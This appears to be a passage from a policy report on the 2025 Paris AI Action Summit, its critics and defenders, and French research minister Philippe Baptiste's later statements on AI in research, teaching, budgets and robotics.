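The American vice president, JD Vance, thought governments had already paid too much attention to safety. In his speech on 11 February (Vance 2025, *Remarks*), he told the other leaders he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". He said excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting AI now would benefit the companies that already dominated it. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his best-known line, that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

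Vance did not dismiss safety altogether. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic opinion piece, quoted his caveat that not all safety concerns "go out the window". *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new things without asking regulators first.

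Vance's point about incumbents is serious, because large companies can afford lawyers and compliance departments and a start-up may not be able to. But the point is strongest against broad rules that apply to everyone. The Seoul commitments covered only the most advanced models, which few start-ups can afford to build. Much of Vance's criticism of Europe was about content moderation and data protection, which have little to do with whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The Oxford ethicists also replied that a government worried about dominant companies should enforce competition law, and they doubted that the Trump administration would.

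### Openness as an alternative to rules

Supporters of open technology were much happier. The *AI Openness Report* (2025) from OpenUK, a British body that represents the open-source sector, described the summit as a shift "from rules to tools". It reported that people at the summit discussed open source constantly, whereas speakers at Bletchley had reputedly used the term only twice. Three weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released the weights of its R1 model, reportedly trained at a fraction of the usual cost, and this made it easier to argue that open models could compete.

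OpenUK's best example of a tool was ROOST, a project launched at the summit with $30 million to develop open-source safety software. Its backers included Yann LeCun, who had spoken in Palaiseau, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Free safety tools are useful, especially to small companies that cannot build their own. But they protect people only when developers choose to install them, so they can make a rule cheaper to follow but do not replace it.

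Some campaigners were pleased by a narrower development, the attention given to the sustainability of AI. Müller and Spielkamp wrote in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, that the issue had entered international politics and was there to stay.

### A showcase for France

Cafétech argued that the summit had become a promotional exercise for France. It compared the event with Choose France, Macron's annual meeting for foreign investors, and expected people to remember only the €109 billion. It also saw how little the summit dealt with risk as part of a longer reversal in French policy. France had at first supported regulating AI but later fought parts of the EU's AI Act, repeating objections from Mistral and its lobbyist Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

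Macron was open about the summit's promotional aim, telling investors that they should choose France and Europe for AI and that "this is exactly what this summit is about". He defended this aim by arguing that Europe could not shape a technology it did not build. He also supported regulation more firmly than Vance, who had asked for international rules that would foster AI and not strangle it. Macron said rules were necessary "for AI to move forward". According to DW, he used his closing address to call for less red tape and for regulation that would make AI trustworthy.

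The organisers' best argument was the breadth of participation. The British had invited about 100 people to Bletchley, while more than 1,000 came to Paris, from over 100 countries. About twice as many governments and regional bodies signed the Paris declaration as had signed Bletchley's, including China. Countries that had never had a say in AI governance took part. But such a large group could agree on very little, and the two governments with the most developed safety institutes still did not sign. The summit's size does not fully explain the declaration's omissions, because most of the countries that had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley also signed in Paris.

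Baptiste hardly figured in this argument. Amodei's statement, the CSIS and Oxford analyses, the BBC's report and Cafétech's critique do not mention him, and no other critic or defender of the summit has been found who did. Critics targeted the declaration, Macron and the technology companies.

### After Paris

CSIS reported that some European officials were so disappointed with the results that they considered asking for an end to the summits. India, which had co-chaired the Paris meeting, hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its title, the AI Impact Summit, again left out the word "safety". Forbes contrasted the celebratory mood in India with the alarm at that year's conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris.

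In July 2026, 17 months after Current AI's launch, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that it had only just begun spending. Commitments stood at a little over $400 million, including €100 million from France, against a five-year target of $2.5 billion. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, wants to build a free "public option" for AI and stresses that the backers expect no financial return. One backer is Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which is awkward for an alternative to the big technology companies, though its backing does not give DeepMind control.

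Macron returned to safety on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, and so did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported the main criticism, that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The Seoul commitments had a deadline and required each company to name a level of risk at which it would stop. Google and Meta signed those commitments in 2024 but not the Paris Call, which the United States and China did not sign either.

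## What Baptiste said about AI, research and openness after the summit

The fullest record of Baptiste's views on AI found for this report is the transcript of a hearing on 19 February 2025, eight days after the summit closed. The National Assembly's committee on culture and education questioned him for nearly two hours, mostly about university finances, student poverty and campus unrest. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 28* (2025), three deputies asked him about AI, and a fourth cited the summit as a reminder that France had to invest in skills. Baptiste himself did not mention the summit.

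### AI in laboratories and lecture halls

He told the deputies that AI had already arrived in research laboratories, while many industries were still expecting it. Few of his colleagues, he said, wrote papers without generative AI. He thought the bigger change was in experimental work, citing materials science, biology, drug research and the handling of very large datasets, and said this was only the beginning.

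He gave no examples, but the mathematician Tony Lelièvre of the École des Ponts described one a year later, in HEC Paris' *India Summit Asks If AI Can Scale Without Breaking Trust* (2026). To simulate how a protein behaves, researchers generate many of its possible shapes, each as often as the laws of physics predict. Conventional methods can be very slow. A generative model may be faster, but the researchers then have to check that it produces the shapes in the right proportions. Lelièvre considered this an open research problem.

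Baptiste also said it was impossible to go on designing courses as if AI did not exist. He wanted students to learn early what it is, how its algorithms work and what its limits are. When a deputy asked whether health training should move to the health ministry, he replied that future doctors would practise for forty years with tools that change quickly, so they needed contact with research and with other disciplines, including computing and AI. On the shortage of women in science, he said women made up 22% of the researchers in mathematics and computer science at the public research bodies.

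In the passage on teaching, Baptiste said that AI "only repeats and connects what already exists", though with more grace than a parrot. He also said that it introduces and reproduces biases that people have to spot.

### How well the parrot remark holds up

The remark is a sound warning to students about bias, as the surgeon and nurse example at Palaiseau showed. But it is too narrow as an account of what AI can discover, and it is hard to reconcile with what Baptiste had just told the deputies about laboratories, because a tool that only repeated existing knowledge could hardly transform materials science or drug research.

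In an interview with HEC Paris, Lelièvre gave AlphaFold as an example of a breakthrough. Google DeepMind trained the system on proteins whose shapes scientists had measured, and it predicts the shapes of proteins that nobody has measured. These predictions build on existing knowledge, but they are also new information for biologists.

Baptiste had also said "connects", which could cover a prediction of this kind because it connects known facts. But much of what human scientists discover also connects known facts, so on that reading the remark no longer describes a limit of AI. Yann LeCun had made a similar case about AI's limits in Palaiseau less than two weeks earlier.

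Lelièvre's own caution would serve students better. Scientists often have little data, so they need to test a model on problems where they already know the answer and find out when it stops being reliable. Students taught that AI only repeats what exists may look for old prejudices in its output and miss new errors.

### The risks he named

Baptiste named three risks at the hearing. He opened by saying that disinformation was damaging the truth, that social networks and sometimes AI amplified this disinformation, and that research had to guarantee accuracy in response. He raised bias in his answer on teaching, and he warned about fabricated research when replying to Violette Spillebout, a deputy from Macron's party.

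Baptiste did not talk about people using AI to make weapons or mount large cyberattacks, or about humans losing control of it. No deputy asked him about these risks, and the committee's members had little reason to, since it deals with education and culture. His silence is therefore weak evidence of what he thinks. The conservative deputy Virginie Duby-Muller gave him an opening when she cited a poll in which 61% of French people saw AI as more of a threat than an opportunity. But she asked about reliable scientific data, and he answered with the uses of AI in laboratories and teaching.

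Baptiste is generally optimistic. In his handover speech two months earlier, he had said that nobody could love science without believing in progress. He explained that he meant people could understand and solve new problems together, not that technology would solve everything. Someone who also thinks that AI only recombines what exists has less reason to fear that it will escape control, but Baptiste is not on record as drawing that conclusion.

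### Openness as a defence against fake papers

Spillebout had asked about journals that publish papers without peer review, and about how the ministry would promote the proper use of AI. Baptiste replied that the main thing was to trust the scientific communities. He said the state should give them tools, and cited the ministry's long-running work on open source, open data and the sharing of research data. But he said the decisions "must not be national", and that researchers could organise themselves by field and reach international positions, for example through their journals.

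Sharing data makes fraud easier to catch. Readers who have only the finished paper must trust its tables, but with the data and code they can rerun the analysis and look for impossible or copied numbers. This works less well when an AI model can also invent plausible data, and it works only if somebody takes the time to check. Predatory journals earn money from papers that nobody checks, so they have no motive to ask for data.

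Leaving the rules to scientists has advantages. A minister who decided which papers were sound would threaten academic freedom, and a French rule would not bind a journal in another country. But scientific communities move slowly, and universities often judge researchers by how much they publish, which gives people a reason to produce fake papers. The ministry has some influence over those incentives through funding and careers, which Baptiste did not discuss.

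These remarks concern the openness of research. Baptiste did not say at the hearing whether AI companies should publish their models' weights, a question the summit declaration had left vague, so his support for open data does not show that he supports open models. The two carry different risks, since a powerful model might help a criminal in ways that a shared dataset of river levels, for example, would not.

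### Sovereignty and the budget

Baptiste told the deputies he had two priorities, sovereignty and young people. He defined sovereignty as the ability of the French and other Europeans to plan their own future and not depend on others for their strategic interests, and he said research secured it. He wanted the state's programme agencies, which steer research in fields of national importance, to set priorities in AI, space, health and electronic components and avoid spreading money too thinly.

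The opposition doubted that the money was available. Marie Mesmeur, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, said funding for research and higher education would fall from €31.83 billion in the 2024 budget to €30.90 billion in the 2025 bill. She said this cut of €930 million, or €1.5 billion after inflation, equalled 11,200 lecturers' posts, and that 60 of the 75 universities had run a deficit in 2024.

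Baptiste accepted the €930 million figure but said it was wrong to suggest that the cut fell on universities, research and student life. Mesmeur had used the total for a budget heading that several ministries share and that also covers the dismantling of nuclear installations. Baptiste said his own ministry's part had risen by €137 million. The universities' programme gained €300 million, and the CNRS would cover about €100 million from its cash reserves. He promised that no research programme would stop.

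Both figures can be right, because they cover different things, and Baptiste's is the better guide to his ministry. But the increase is small, at about half of one per cent if another deputy's figure of €26.8 billion for the higher education and research budget is right. Duby-Muller, who was much friendlier to the government, said the extra money would not make up for inflation. Of the universities' €300 million, €200 million went on pension costs, which fund no new teaching or research. In real terms, there was probably less to spend on research and teaching than the year before.

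He also pointed out that his total excluded France 2030, the investment plan that funds the IA Clusters and most of the AI strategy. AI was therefore better protected than many other subjects. But France 2030 grants pay for particular projects, so a university that wins one may still struggle to cover its running costs.

### From the interview to the robots

A month later, on 19 March, Baptiste opened a review of the law that sets research spending up to 2030. In an interview that day with News Tank (2025), he said he wanted research to stay "very free" while also serving European defence and strategic independence. His one remark about AI concerned researchers who work with companies. He said French rules let public researchers advise companies, but a researcher who wants to do paid research for a company can face a conflict of interest with the laboratory. He said this was an obstacle in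 fields such as AI, where some wanted to spend a day or two a week in a company. He went little further than saying, "We should probably think about it."

Lelièvre told HEC Paris that AI companies hired his students but that joint projects with these companies were harder to arrange than in older fields of scientific computing, so little knowledge came back. Part-time posts could keep some good people in public laboratories, but they could also work against the openness Baptiste had defended in February, because a company may want to keep secret the data and code that other scientists need to check a result.

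That spring he and Clara Chappaz also welcomed the selection of AI Factory France, a project in the European supercomputing programme EuroHPC (ministry list of press releases). In April he told senators he wanted to attract researchers from the United States. For those without a full professorship, he had in mind packages of about €1 million over three years to cover their pay, team and equipment (News Tank). He admitted he could not say how many would come.

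His most concrete AI measure came on 12 June 2025 at VivaTech, the Paris technology fair. He announced three schemes for AI and robotics with Chappaz, the industry minister Marc Ferracci and Bruno Bonnell of France 2030, according to the French government's *France 2030* (2025). The one closest to his ministry was a €30 million research programme led by the CNRS. It would pay for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and engineers to study how robots move, perceive their surroundings and adapt, and how they can use less energy. Baptiste called the combination of AI and robotics "an unprecedented scientific challenge" and a tremendous opportunity.

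In the same announcement, the French government presented two projects related to openness and control. One, with €3 million of state support, would take an open-source approach to putting specialised language models into robots for hospitals, shops and hotels. The other, Pendragon, was an armed forces project to have groups of robots carry out missions together within two years. The government listed keeping the robots aligned with their original mission among the difficulties. Of the documents found with Baptiste's name on them, this one comes closest to addressing the problem of controlling AI, but Pendragon was not his project and he did not comment on it.

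Another of the three schemes, "Pionniers de l'IA", opened in September 2025 and was to fund risky AI projects by start-ups and laboratories. Anne Le Hénanff, by then the minister for AI, and Bonnell presented the government's 28 new winners in June 2026, according to the French government's *France 2030* (2026).

When Baptiste became a full minister in October 2025, he also took on the space portfolio. The Assemblée nationale listed him under the new title at a budget hearing on 28 October. His ministry did not regain responsibility for AI, since Le Hénanff worked under the economy minister.

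### What the auditors found

The Cour des comptes reviewed the national AI strategy in November 2025 and gave its most favorable assessment to research. France ranked third in the world for AI research and training, and more than 4,000 French researchers worked on AI. The country had climbed from thirteenth to fifth in a year in one general index of AI strength.

The auditors were much harsher on spending and on teaching outside the specialist courses. The state had planned about a third less for 2023 to 2025 than it first announced, and by the end of June 2025 it had spent only 35% of that reduced sum. Universities and other training bodies were still behind in adapting their courses to AI. Essential work in schools and universities still had to be designed and carried out.

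Baptiste had told deputies in February that this task was unavoidable. He had been in office for only a few months when the auditors did their fieldwork, between March and May 2025, so he does not deserve most of the blame, or much credit for the ranking. But his ministry is responsible for adapting ordinary courses, while most AI policy is outside its control, so this work is a fairer test of his record than anything agreed at the summit.

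### The Collège de France, February 2026

A year after the summit, Paris universities and business schools held a conference at the Collège de France to take stock. Institut Polytechnique de Paris had scheduled Baptiste's closing speech for 18:30, but no text or account of it has turned up. He probably gave the speech, since HEC Paris counted three ministers among the participants and its magazine, *Dare*, published his comments on the conference themes.

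He told the magazine that the government had invested heavily in research, particularly in clusters such as Hi! Paris and PR[AI]RIE. But he said France could not simply follow the path of "hard and pure generative AI", because in competing with the United States and China "we'll probably hit a wall". His main reason was energy. "We simply can't continue with the models we have today," he said, with data centres "dominating our space".

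The wall Baptiste meant seems to be one facing France, a smaller country that cannot outspend its rivals, rather than a limit on what generative AI can do. If so, the later advances by American laboratories do not contradict him and, if anything, make being behind a greater disadvantage.

His view of data centres is harder to reconcile with the summit, which Macron had used to court data-centre investors by promoting France's nuclear electricity. Baptiste was talking about research priorities, and a government can build data centres while funding research into ways of needing fewer. Still, he was now calling unrealistic what Macron had presented as an advantage for France.

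Vicky Kalogeiton of École Polytechnique told the conference that image-generating models could do very well with less data, less computing power and fewer parameters. Such models can run on a robot, and their developers can know exactly which images were used to train them, which helps with copyright and privacy. But when HEC Paris asked what she would tell decision-makers, she replied that "more compute can help a lot". Scale remains an advantage because a laboratory with more chips can use the same efficient methods on a larger model.

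### The €655 million

On 16 June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced a further €655 million for AI from France 2030. The money was to support infrastructure, computing capacity, research, companies and industrial sectors, according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026). The share for public research is unknown because no breakdown has been found, and "research" could also include work inside companies.

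The press concentrated on a chatbot for about a million state employees. Stanciuc (2026), in *France to spend €655m on AI*, presented it as the main use of the money. But Maddyness put its cost at around €700,000, about a thousandth of the €655 million, so nearly all the money must be for something else. The chatbot will also help researchers apply for public funding. Baptiste had told deputies in 2025 that scientists found the constant calls for project proposals deeply irritating, and that he wanted to rethink the system.

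The autumn budget bill for 2027 has no article on AI, and the €655 million does not clearly appear in it, according to Boero's *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (2026). This may be because the government is redirecting money already in France 2030, in which case laboratories could benefit without a new budget line. Baptiste announced a €500 million increase for his own ministry compared with 2026, split about equally between higher education and research, according to News Tank's *Mesre*. It is not known how much of the research half will go to AI.

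No later statement by Baptiste on catastrophic misuse or loss of control has been found. Molierac reported in *Souveraineté et emplois* (2026) that senators called Le Hénanff to discuss the government's AI strategy on 4 November 2026. Baptiste appeared before the Senate's culture committee on 17 November. The summary in Public Sénat's *Budget 2027* (2026) covers strained university finances, France's decline in international research and the one-euro student meal, which he promised to keep, but does not mention AI.
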